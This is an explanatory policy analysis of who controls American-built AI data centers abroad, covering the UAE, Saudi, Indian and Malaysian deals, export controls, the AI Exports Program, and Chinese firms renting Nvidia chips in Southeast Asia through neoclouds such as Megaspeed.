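# American-built AI data centers abroad and the risk of a handover to Chinese operators

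## What is the scenario, and who controls an AI data center abroad?

An AI data center is a building or group of nearby buildings that houses computers specialized for artificial intelligence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, counts several buildings as one data center when they share a hardware owner or facility operator and are within about ten kilometers of each other. Companies use these sites to experiment on AI models, train them and serve them to customers. American firms have built much of this infrastructure at home, but they also finance, equip and run sites in the Gulf, Asia and elsewhere.

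One worry about American-built AI data centers abroad is that a host country could hand them over to a Chinese operator. Suppose an American cloud company makes a deal with a host country to build and run a data center there. The company pays for the buildings, ships in tens of thousands of Nvidia chips under an American export license and sends engineers to run them. For some years, it sets the rules for who may log in and what they may do through its terms of service. Then the contract comes up for renewal, or the host's relations with Washington worsen, and the host hires a Chinese company to run the data center instead. The chips stay where they are, but the new company now controls the accounts and allows work that the American company had forbidden.

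As of December 2026, no host country is publicly known to have completed a handover of an American-built AI data center to Chinese operators. Chinese companies already rent time on American chips in third countries, but this falls short of a handover. The rest of the analysis is mostly inference from similar cases, and some of it is conjecture.

In February 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI developer Anthropic, said he would welcome data centers in Africa "as long as they're not owned by China". He was answering Dwarkesh Patel, who had asked in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* how poor countries could still catch up once labor stops being the scarce resource. Amodei moved straight on to drug companies without saying who would hold a host country to this condition, or for how long. The condition also wouldn't prevent every handover, because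 it covers only ownership. A data center owned by an African government but run by a Chinese cloud company would meet it, though Amodei would presumably object.

Amodei addressed the problem somewhat more directly in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a month before the interview. He warned that less democratic governments with large data centers on their soil "could in principle expropriate the datacenters" and use the AI inside for their own ends. He ranked this well below the danger from the Chinese state, thought that only very large sites posed much risk, and saw some advantage in building abroad if companies from democracies kept control. On balance, he advised caution about very large sites in countries where the rule of law is weaker. By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he was proposing a coalition of democracies whose members share chips freely and deny them to adversaries.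 This would give a host country a reason to follow the coalition's rules, since its next shipment would depend on it, but it does less to protect the machines already on the host's territory.

### The layers of a site

A data center has six layers, and a different party can hold each one. Much of the confusion about who "has" a data center comes from treating it as one object.

The host country almost always controls a data center's land and power, through permits, grid connections and often the power stations themselves. In Saudi Arabia, according to the Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI), the energy ministry is adding generating capacity for data centers while the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund finances the construction program of Humain, a Saudi AI company. The building may belong to an American cloud company or to a local landlord. The BBC's *The Gulf bets big on AI as it seeks the 'new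 oil'* reports that the large campus in Abu Dhabi meant for OpenAI and other American firms is being built by Khazna, which is majority-owned by the state-linked Emirati company G42.

The chips are a separate asset with a separate owner. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. But a host firm can own chips too. *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, a 2025 Just Security analysis, considered a version of the Abu Dhabi deal in which G42 would own the entire cluster and American companies would have the exclusive right to rent their portion.

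Cloud operation is the layer above the chips and the one that matters most in the scenario. The operator runs the computers day to day and decides who may log in. It works through a control plane, the software that assigns machines to users, checks identities and applies updates, and it often runs that software from another country. The next layer is the models. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model on suitable machines. The developers of the best-known models mostly rent their hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. The top layer is the customers. Those who rent space or computing power in somebody else's data center are its tenants, so a firm like OpenAI can be a tenant at one layer and a supplier at the next.

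A host can therefore have strong control over the bottom of the stack and weak control over the middle. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), a technical tutorial, separates legal sovereignty, meaning jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to see what a system is doing and make it run. A government that owns the land, the building and even the chips has legal sovereignty and can cut the power, but it may not be able to keep a cluster of this size working without the foreign engineers and the foreign control plane. CSET, Georgetown University's technology policy center, similarly notes that national AI strategies may seek sovereignty over some components while leaving states dependent on foreign providers for others. American vendors now meet the demand for sovereignty with "sovereign" packages that promise more domestic control over computing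 and data. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these often rearrange the dependence rather than remove it.

The bottom layers still matter. A researcher named Pilz told Transformer, a publication on AI policy, that the more computing power is outside the United States, the less influence Washington has over whether people use it responsibly. The country that houses the machines gains a say over safety regulation, copyright and who can use the chips.

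### Training a model and running it

A new operator could use a site only for the kinds of work it can support. Training produces a model. Thousands of chips, wired together to act as one machine, process an enormous amount of data for weeks or months and adjust the model's weights a little at each step. Running a model, or inference, means loading the finished weights onto chips and computing answers to users' requests. Inference needs fewer chips at a time and can easily be divided among many sites.

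Companies also want to put the two in different places. Inference benefits from being near users, who notice delay, whereas a training run can take place almost anywhere with enough power, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Training capacity is scarcer. An Oxford count of 225 cloud regions (clusters of large linked data centers), described in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, found that 132 had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, 24 of which had infrastructure for training.

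Training and inference are not cleanly separated inside a company. OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and in 2024 most of the R&D share went to experiments rather than final training runs. Many chips can be used for either purpose. But the distinction matters in a handover because a Chinese company that took over a site would not automatically receive the weights of the American models that had run there. If the developers withdrew the weights in time, the company would have to bring its own models, use ones that anybody can download, or train new ones. A site suited only to inference would let the company serve models, which is commercially valuable, but would give it little ability to build better ones. Amodei made the same distinction when he wrote that a host with large data centers could run frontier AI at scale without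 gaining the ability to advance it.

### Four changes that are easy to confuse

People who worry about China's role in foreign data centers may have any of four changes in mind. They touch different layers.

| Change | Land, power and building | Chips | Cloud operation | Models | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Chinese tenant | Same | Same | Same operator | Tenant brings its own | Chinese company joins |
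| Chinese model on unchanged machines | Same | Same | Same operator | Chinese model added or swapped in | Same |
| Change of operator | Usually the same | Same machines, perhaps a new owner | Chinese company replaces the American one | American developers may withdraw theirs | New operator decides |
| State takeover | Host takes over any American share | Host seizes them, or they stand idle | Host runs the site or appoints someone | American developers may withdraw theirs | Host decides |

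A new Chinese tenant changes the site itself the least, and this scenario has the best evidence. Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly through remote access to Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, using the chips over a network without possessing them. This may matter a great deal for the military and commercial balance between the United States and China. But the same operator still runs the site, and it can see how many machines each account is using and close any account.

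Running a Chinese model on the existing machines is even easier. Several Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's servers. A ministry in the host country could load one tomorrow onto machines that an American company runs, without changing any chip, contract or login system.

In a change of operator, a Chinese company takes over running the site from the American one, though the building and the chips can keep their current owners. The Chinese company gains the power to admit or refuse users and to monitor what they do. It can also allow either of the milder changes, which is why a change of operator deserves separate treatment.

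In a state takeover, the host government seizes the site or cancels the American firm's right to run it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel warns investors that a host may rewrite its tax, energy, data or national-security rules after they have invested and can no longer move the asset. Such changes could push an American operator out without a seizure. A takeover would not necessarily put a Chinese company in charge. The host might prefer a national champion, or use the threat of a takeover to get better terms from the Americans.

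Evidence for one of these changes is weak evidence for another. The Chinese tenants in Southeast Asia show that Chinese firms want American chips and can get access to them abroad, but not that any host wants to dismiss an American operator. If anything, they suggest that a handover is less likely, because a Chinese company that can rent what it needs has less reason to run the site.

### How many sites have an American operator to replace

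Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, reviewed 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States, with a combined recorded investment of $360 billion. Their dataset is public. In mid-2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects" such as data centers, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. Where the tool found nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases. People checked every entry by hand.

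The team counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center's operations or provided cloud services there, but not if it supplied only money or hardware. An American cloud company in a local landlord's building can therefore count as the operator. This definition suits the present question because such a company controls the logins.

By this definition, American companies operate 18% of the projects, which account for 48% of the investment value. The 48% figure, which is the one people quote, is a share of announced dollars, not of buildings or chips. Richardson and colleagues use it as a stand-in for computing power only because most projects don't publish chip counts. The gap between the two figures suggests that American companies run many of the big projects. Among projects that their sponsors described as having AI uses, the American share rises to 27% of projects and 56% of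 value.

Chinese companies operate 8% of the projects and 5% of the value, but those figures include sites inside China. Tables appended to the preprint *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) show that Chinese firms working abroad operate 6% of projects, 1% of value, and almost none of the value of AI projects. Richardson and colleagues also state that foreign companies operate about 53% of the value, which matches the American 48% plus the Chinese 5%. Since most of the Chinese share is inside China, about 49% looks more accurate. American operators were present without Chinese ones in 26 host countries, and Chinese operators without American ones in eight. Both were present in five: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. A switch would presumably be easier in those five, where a Chinese operator already has staff and customers, but the paper does not track whether any site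 has changed hands.

The largest gap in the data is that the team could not identify an operator for 36% of investment value. American companies are known to run 48% of the total, and their share would rise to 84% if they also ran all of the unidentified part. Among projects with a known operator, their share is about 75%. Chinese projects are probably undercounted because there is little public information on them. The search question may also have favored projects that governments like to announce. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the big Gulf agreements of 2025, so the figures describe the market just before the building boom that makes the scenario important now.

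### Why the operator's nationality matters

Under international law, a state can claim authority over what happens on its territory, so the host country keeps its claim even if the operator changes. A state can also claim authority over its own nationals abroad, including companies. Richardson and colleagues call an operator a "jurisdictional hook" because it gives its home government a legal claim over a site in another country. Both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to answer official demands for data wherever it is stored. In principle, a home government could go further and require its operators to keep records of large computing jobs, verify what AI developers say about those jobs, or cut off a customer.

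Richardson and colleagues estimate that about 76% of the world's computing capacity falls under some form of American jurisdiction. They start with an outside estimate that 54% is on American soil and add 48% of the remaining 46%. They call the result an initial estimate, since it uses dollars as a measure of computing power and generalizes to the world from one incomplete sample. Jurisdiction also does not guarantee control. Two or three governments may claim the same machines at once, and the outcome then depends on who can enforce an order and whether the company cooperates.

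Replacing an American operator with a Chinese one would end the leverage Washington has through the company and give Beijing similar leverage. Chinese firms already appear to take this kind of government leverage into account. The Carnegie Endowment thinks they most likely prefer renting chips in third countries to renting them in the United States because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily on US soil.

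Washington also has some control over these data centers through export controls on their chips, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers. In November 2026, BIS issued a rule (BIS, 2026) that covers remote access to advanced chips through third countries and some changes of use after delivery, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

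An export license is permission from BIS to send controlled goods to a particular user for a particular purpose, and it can come with conditions. American law can also require a license for an in-country transfer, which is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, even if the goods don't move. A change of operator at an existing data center may count as an in-country transfer.

Usage rules are the binding limits on what people may do with the computing power or models at a site. Some come from the host country's law and bind anyone working on its territory. Others come from export licenses and, at least on paper, continue to apply to the chips when the operator changes. The rest are contract terms, such as a cloud company's ban on certain kinds of surveillance or weapons work. These bind only the parties that agreed to them, so an American operator's terms of service stop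 applying when it leaves.

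## What have host countries agreed with American firms so far?

American firms run the computers in most of their large projects abroad, but who owns the chips varies by deal. An American company that owns the chips could, in principle, take them when it leaves, whereas a host firm that owns them would keep the hardware and need only a new operator.

The table compares five arrangements. Most of the contracts are secret, so the entries rest largely on company announcements and press reports.

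| Arrangement | Land and building | Chips | Operator | Main customers | Known terms on exit or change of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus | Abu Dhabi land; G42's subsidiary Khazna builds | Owner not disclosed | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI; Emirati agencies and companies | None published |
| Microsoft in the UAE | Khazna provides at least part | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft's cloud customers | Assurance agreement with G42; text secret |
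| Humain in Saudi Arabia | Humain and local partners | Humain, at least in part | Humain, at least in part | An unnamed American company; Nebius, a Dutch cloud company | None published |
| Google in Visakhapatnam, India | Land from the state government; Indian partners help build | Google | Google | Google and its cloud customers | None published |
| Google in Elmina, Malaysia | Sime Darby Property, a local developer | Google | Google, as tenant of the building | Google and its cloud customers | 20-year lease with two five-year renewal options; the rest is secret |

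### The Abu Dhabi campus

The largest of these projects is the campus that the American and Emirati presidents unveiled in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described a planned five-gigawatt campus with a first phase of one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. G42 would lead a consortium with American partners. Press reports at the time described a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies.

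The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centers in return for the chips, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in 2025 that American companies would operate the Emirati data centers, but he did not say for how long.

Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that Khazna has finished two buildings at the campus and is starting to test them before they enter service. They will provide the first 200 megawatts, or 4% of the planned five gigawatts, and are not publicly known to be serving customers yet.

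The licensed chips were also far fewer than the early figures suggested. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements. At about three kilowatts per chip, the figure implied by Humain's plans in Saudi Arabia, those chips would use roughly 110 megawatts. The American partners could bring in more under their own licenses. No public count shows how many chips have arrived.

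The license figures have mattered less since July 2026. The Emirati government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and American companies operating in the UAE can now get advanced chips without a license, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). The UAE also became the first Arab state in A:5, the group of trusted partners under American export rules, according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026).

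Washington has less control over a later change of operator when chips are shipped without a license. A license can set conditions for a single site, such as who may enter the building. Without one, general export rules still apply, but there are no site-specific conditions to enforce. Washington gave up some of that control in the UAE, where it has the most at stake, presumably because it now trusts the Emirati government more. Freifeld noted that the Commerce Department justified the change partly by citing the UAE's help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Chip access has therefore become part of a wider security relationship.

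The war has also changed the plans for the campus. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Straits Times reports that the first phase should go ahead with added protection, but that officials now expect to spread the later phases across the country, with some facilities underground. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Separate sites might be easier to hand over one at a time than a single campus, but nobody involved has suggested this.

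### Microsoft, G42 and the removal of Chinese equipment

Microsoft's deal with G42 is the best-documented case of a host-country firm giving up Chinese ties in exchange for American technology. G42 had used equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, and its investment arm had held shares in Chinese firms including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The Straits Times describes G42 as controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

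By late 2023 these ties threatened G42's supply of American chips. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that December that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. A month later Mike Gallagher, chair of the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42. In February 2024 G42's investment arm said it had sold its Chinese holdings. Press reports said that Lunate, a newer Abu Dhabi fund also linked to Sheikh Tahnoun, had taken over the arm's management. The people behind G42 may therefore have kept ties to Chinese companies after G42 cut its own.

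Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. The New York Times reported that G42 also agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations, under security terms the companies worked out with the American government.

Microsoft and G42 put these commitments into an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, it is a contract between the companies that gives assurances to the American and Emirati governments. Microsoft says the agreement is binding and covers security, export controls and the responsible use of AI. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London. Microsoft would therefore not have to rely on Emirati courts and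 could pursue G42's assets in other countries.

Neither company has published the text, so outsiders can't read its limits on surveillance. The closest public wording is Microsoft's general code of conduct for its AI services, which prohibits persistent tracking of people without their valid consent. That code applies to Microsoft's customers everywhere and would no longer apply to the site if Microsoft left.

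When the Commerce Department licensed chips for a Microsoft-run site in the UAE in late 2024, it reportedly required Microsoft to bar anyone working for the Chinese government or for an organization headquartered in China from the site. This is the closest any reported term comes to ruling out a Chinese operator, because a company can't run a data center that its staff may not enter. But the condition binds Microsoft, as the license holder, and doesn't oblige the UAE to keep Microsoft. It also may not cover chips that arrived later without a license.

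Three parties can check whether G42 keeps its commitments, and each has a reason to be lenient. Microsoft has a board seat and a contract it can enforce, but it is also G42's shareholder and supplier. The American government can ask for reports and inspect licensed chips, but it wants good relations with an ally. The Emirati government receives assurances from G42, but its national security adviser controls the company. No independent audit of the equipment removal is public.

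Microsoft's own capacity in the UAE has grown since then. In November 2025 it put its total investment there at $15.2 billion from 2023 to 2029, including its stake in G42. It said it already had computing power equal to 21,500 Nvidia A100s, a chip from 2020, and licenses for the equivalent of 60,400 more. It planned to supply this second batch as GB300s, which are each several times as powerful as an A100, so the number of physical chips is much smaller. The 35,000 GB300s that Washington licensed for G42 that month have several times the computing power of Microsoft's second batch. Microsoft and Khazna also announced another 200 megawatts of data center capacity, due before the end of 2026.

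The G42 case shows that a host firm will break with Chinese suppliers when it needs American chips and can't get them otherwise. It is weaker evidence of what the firm would do once it has them, because G42 gave up its Chinese equipment before most of the chips arrived, when Washington's leverage was strongest. That leverage will last as long as G42 wants the next generation of chips.

### Humain in Saudi Arabia

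Saudi Arabia, by contrast, has put a state company, Humain, at the center of nearly every layer. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, owns most of Humain. The state oil company Aramco has a 49% stake, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). At its launch in May 2025, Humain announced that it would buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, starting with 18,000. In November 2025 the Commerce Department gave Humain the same allowance as G42, up to 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent.

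Humain's latest plans are more modest. In October 2026 it announced up to 84 megawatts of new capacity using Nvidia chips, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that Humain estimates the new capacity will take about 27,000 chips. Installation was due to begin in the last quarter of 2026 and continue in 2027 with a newer generation of chips. No public figures show how much of Humain's capacity is running or how many chips it has received.

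The financing suggests that Humain will build power capacity before it buys most of the chips to use it. In November 2026, Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million. Nexithon Technologies reports that about $293 million of this is for chips drawing 25 megawatts, while about $373 million is for substations and power lines that could serve a gigawatt, forty times as much. This grid infrastructure would be useful whichever country supplied the later chips.

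Humain is also building on the Red Sea coast at Oxagon, the industrial zone of Saudi Arabia's new-city project, Neom. Humain and the Saudi developer DataVolt have started work there on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Humain's first customer for its Neom campus is the European company Nebius, according to the headline of Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026).

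Where Humain already owns the chips and runs the computers, Saudi Arabia would not have to dismiss an American operator to bring in a Chinese one. Humain could hire a Chinese company as a contractor or rent computing power to one. The American limits on this would be the conditions of Humain's chip licenses, its need for more chips, and the objections of its American customers. Amazon's separate cloud region in the kingdom is closer to the usual model, in which an American company controls the logins. It was due to launch in 2026 (Combs, 2026, *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*).

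### Google in India and Malaysia

Google's projects in India and Malaysia leave the host with much less to hand over. In October 2025 Google said it would spend about $15 billion over five years on an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, a port city in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. The state is providing land. The telecoms company Airtel and AdaniConneX, a joint venture of the Indian conglomerate Adani, are helping to build the data centers and their connections. The plan is for at least a gigawatt of capacity, none of which is publicly known to be running. The project came after the announcements of May 2025, so there is no figure from that month to compare it with.

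Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and runs its data centers with its own software. If it left Visakhapatnam, the Indian partners would still have buildings and power connections but perhaps no working cluster. A Chinese operator would also be unlikely in India, which banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020.

Malaysia is a more plausible setting for a handover because Chinese companies already rent computing power there. In 2024, Sime Darby Property, a Malaysian developer, agreed to build a data center at Elmina, outside Kuala Lumpur, and lease it to a Google subsidiary for 20 years, with two options to renew for five years each. Google operates the computers inside but doesn't own the building. A second, larger lease on the same terms followed later that year. Neither company has published how much computing capacity is running, how many chips Google has installed,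 or who may take over the lease.

When the lease ends, the landlord may look for a new tenant, which could be a Chinese company. But that company would be renting an empty building and would have to bring its own chips. It would not get a large, working cluster of American chips, which is what matters most in a handover.

### The American AI Exports Program

These deals came about one at a time. The Trump administration has since tried to organize such exports through the American AI Exports Program, which it created by executive order in July 2025. The program aims to make the United States the world's main AI supplier and to counter China's influence, according to the Institute for Progress' *America's AI Exports Program*.

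Companies apply in groups called consortia, each led by an American "anchor member". A consortium must offer a "full-stack" package, which means something for every layer of an AI system. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) lists five layers:

1. chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services;
2. systems for preparing and labeling data;
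3. AI models;
4. security;
5. applications for particular uses, such as health care or government administration.

The hardware layer should normally have at least 51% American content by value. An American-controlled company must normally own the models, though the rules are more flexible for open-weight ones. The consortium may not include members, subcontractors or local partners from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. In exceptional cases, a "national champion" from the host country can be the main supplier of hardware or cloud services in its own market. A company like G42 or Humain might fit that description.

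In return, the government promotes the package to foreign buyers and may speed up its export license reviews and refer it for public financing. It does not guarantee a license, a loan or a sale. Companies submitted 78 applications by July 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The Commerce Department selected 33 consortia in November, led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) adds that a second track opened on November 30 for groups formed around a specific foreign deal, which need to supply only the layers the deal requires. The program is now called the American SI Exports Program because the administration now calls AI "Super Intelligence."

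Five months before the selection, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argued in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the program left the main strategic decisions to industry. The government had not told companies which markets it cared about or what foreign buyers wanted, so it was likely to support deals that companies would have made anyway. They wanted the program to focus on serious customers in countries that could side with either Washington or Beijing, and on uses that would be costly to move to another supplier. They also wanted support to depend on basic safeguards, such as checking customers' identities and preventing chip smuggling.

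They acknowledge that this is difficult because deals that need government help often have the weakest business case, and countries where China is a real competitor often most want to keep both American and Chinese options open. An American operator whose data center has too few customers could want to leave, and a host that wants to keep its options open might welcome a Chinese replacement.

Winter-Levy and Tawil prefer uses that are expensive to move, which could also deter a host country from switching to a Chinese operator. If a ministry has built its tax system or hospital records around American software, changing operators becomes expensive whatever the contract allows. But host governments may resist becoming so dependent. Winter-Levy and Tawil think Washington should rarely initiate deals itself, and when it does, they suggest letting several American firms compete so that the buyer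 does not feel tied to one vendor. This would make the offer more attractive, but it might also make a later move to a Chinese company easier if the buyer insists on systems that any vendor can run.

The second track partly answers their criticism because it starts from real deals, but it does not settle which countries should come first. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* supports the program and also calls for stronger guarantees that adversaries will not gain access to the exported technology.

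### Does anything forbid a later change of operator?

No published term in these arrangements clearly forbids a host country from replacing an American operator with a Chinese one. Doing so would go against the purpose of the UAE's promise to cut its AI ties with China, but neither the wording of that promise nor any penalty for breaking it is public. The reported license condition on Microsoft's site would keep Chinese staff out, but it applies only to the chips it covers.

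The export program has a similar gap. To receive American support, a consortium must tell the International Trade Administration who will build, own and operate what it sells, and it cannot include Chinese companies as members or local partners. But the agency's notice requires no commitments from the foreign buyer and has no rule about who may run the system after the consortium leaves.

The secret contracts may well be stricter. Large leases and cloud agreements often restrict a party's right to transfer the contract, and OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft very likely asked for such protection. But such a clause usually protects the companies that signed it, and they can agree to waive it. It may also end with the contract, which is when a host would find it easiest to change operators.

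## How far do Chinese firms and models already use American chips abroad?

Chinese companies already rent American chips in Southeast Asia, and Chinese models run on American-owned machines. Both happened through ordinary contracts, without any government having to seize a data center or dismiss an American operator.

### How a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia

Chinese customers often go through a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. The best-documented example is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American investigators suspect of helping to get Nvidia chips into China. Reuters reviewed 110 entries in its internal records from 2024 and 2025, and The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest. Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead, so the records are better evidence of how the business works than of what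 it delivered. The steps are roughly these:

1. The neocloud leases space and power from a landlord. In May 2025 Megaspeed recorded a seven-year agreement worth $897 million for 96 megawatts from YTL DC South, a Malaysian data center company.
2. It buys servers. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, placed some of its largest orders with Aivres Systems, a Californian supplier with ownership links to the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur.
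3. The Chinese customer signs up through a subsidiary outside China. Alibaba used Apex Enterprise Solutions, a company it owns in Singapore.
4. The neocloud installs and runs the servers, and the customer's engineers log in over the network. The chips stay in Malaysia.

The landlord owns the building, the neocloud owns and operates the chips, and the Chinese company buys computing power. The New York Times found this arrangement at a YTL site in Johor, Malaysia, where Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba, according to The Business Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed Malaysian unit following US chip curbs* (2026).

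Ownership of the machines may matter less than it appears to. In March 2025 Megaspeed recorded refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both deposits work out at about $3.45 million per unit, compared with the roughly $3.2 million that Speedmatrix paid Aivres for each of its own Blackwell modules that summer. If Apex paid those deposits, Alibaba in effect provided the money for the machines, while a Singapore company owned them.

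Renting did not clearly break the earlier American rules because they dealt mainly with where chips went and who bought them. A Chinese company needed a license to buy advanced chips, even through a foreign subsidiary, but a Singaporean or Malaysian company generally did not need one to buy them for use in its own country. When that company then rented out computing time, the customer received results over a network but no chips.

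Officials in Washington described this differently. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), its chair, John Moolenaar, called it a loophole that China had exploited "for years", which suggests that he thought the old rules allowed it. BIS presented its November 2026 rule as a way to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster considers the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier remote-access deals contestable. No court is publicly known to have settled whether those deals were legal.

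### How much capacity Chinese customers have reserved

No public count covers all the capacity in Southeast Asia that serves Chinese customers. The Megaspeed records give figures for one supplier, which became Nvidia's largest customer in the region, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report. The table shows Speedmatrix's largest orders from Aivres. The chip counts are estimates based on standard designs, with eight chips in each H100 or H200 server and 72 in each GB300 module.

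| Order | Recorded value | Estimated chips |
|---|---|---|
| 249 GB300 modules | $804 million | 17,900 |
| 2,362 H100 servers | $578 million | 18,900 |
| 2,248 H200 servers | $547 million | 18,000 |
| 1,088 H100 servers | $265 million | 8,700 |
| 818 H200 servers | $199 million | 6,500 |

These orders come to about 70,000 chips. The often-quoted total of $13.3 billion is a poor measure of capacity because it adds up deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping deals.

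Two of the orders closely match Alibaba's contracts. Apex had a $445 million agreement for 2,248 computing modules, the same number as the H200 servers in the largest H200 order. Another Apex agreement, worth $1.1 billion, was for 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). That is exactly the combined capacity of 249 GB300 modules, each with 72 chips and a rated speed of 180 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic. So Speedmatrix probably bought both sets of machines for Alibaba, which would give Alibaba access to about 36,000 chips through this one supplier. About 18,000 of them would be GB300s, roughly half the number that Washington licensed for G42 in November 2025.

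The true figure could be much higher or lower. The 615 modules in the March 2025 deposit would hold about 44,000 more chips if they had the same design, but Reuters lists no hardware purchase large enough to supply them. Some of the machines may never have arrived. In early 2026 Indonesian police raided Megaspeed's local unit at the US government's request and found unused racks but no Nvidia chips, according to a Hindustan Times headline. Megaspeed's records include an Indonesian project for Apex with 625 systems, but it's unclear whether the police searched that site.

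### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), a Reuters explainer. Its revenue rose from nothing in 2023 to $294 million in 2024, and its assets rose from $33 million to $3 billion. Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, was its managing director for part of 2023.

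Investigators mainly suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips into China, a separate matter from renting chips to Alibaba. Diversion would have broken the old export rules as well as the new ones. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In November 2026 it said it had cooperated with American inspections and hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Bloomberg reported later that month that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data center with links to Alice Huang, but those links do not show that Megaspeed supplied the chips.

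The American investigation moved slowly. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) explains its history, and 黃 (2026) gives the dates in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*, a Taiwanese news report on the statement. The Commerce Department opened a case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sale list that June. The same month, BIS and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the statement describes as its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, but the statement announced no charges.

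Megaspeed kept making deals during the investigation. It recorded the YTL lease about a year after the case opened. Speedmatrix ordered 249 GB300 modules in July 2025, a month after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and placed the order through Aivres rather than Nvidia. If Aivres delivered the modules, Nvidia's no-sale list had little effect on a customer that could buy elsewhere.

The case became a public scandal in November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after admitting to affairs, including one with Alice Huang, whom some accuse of spying for Beijing. China denies the spying allegations, as The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* (2026) notes. Nvidia's board brought him back less than two weeks later.

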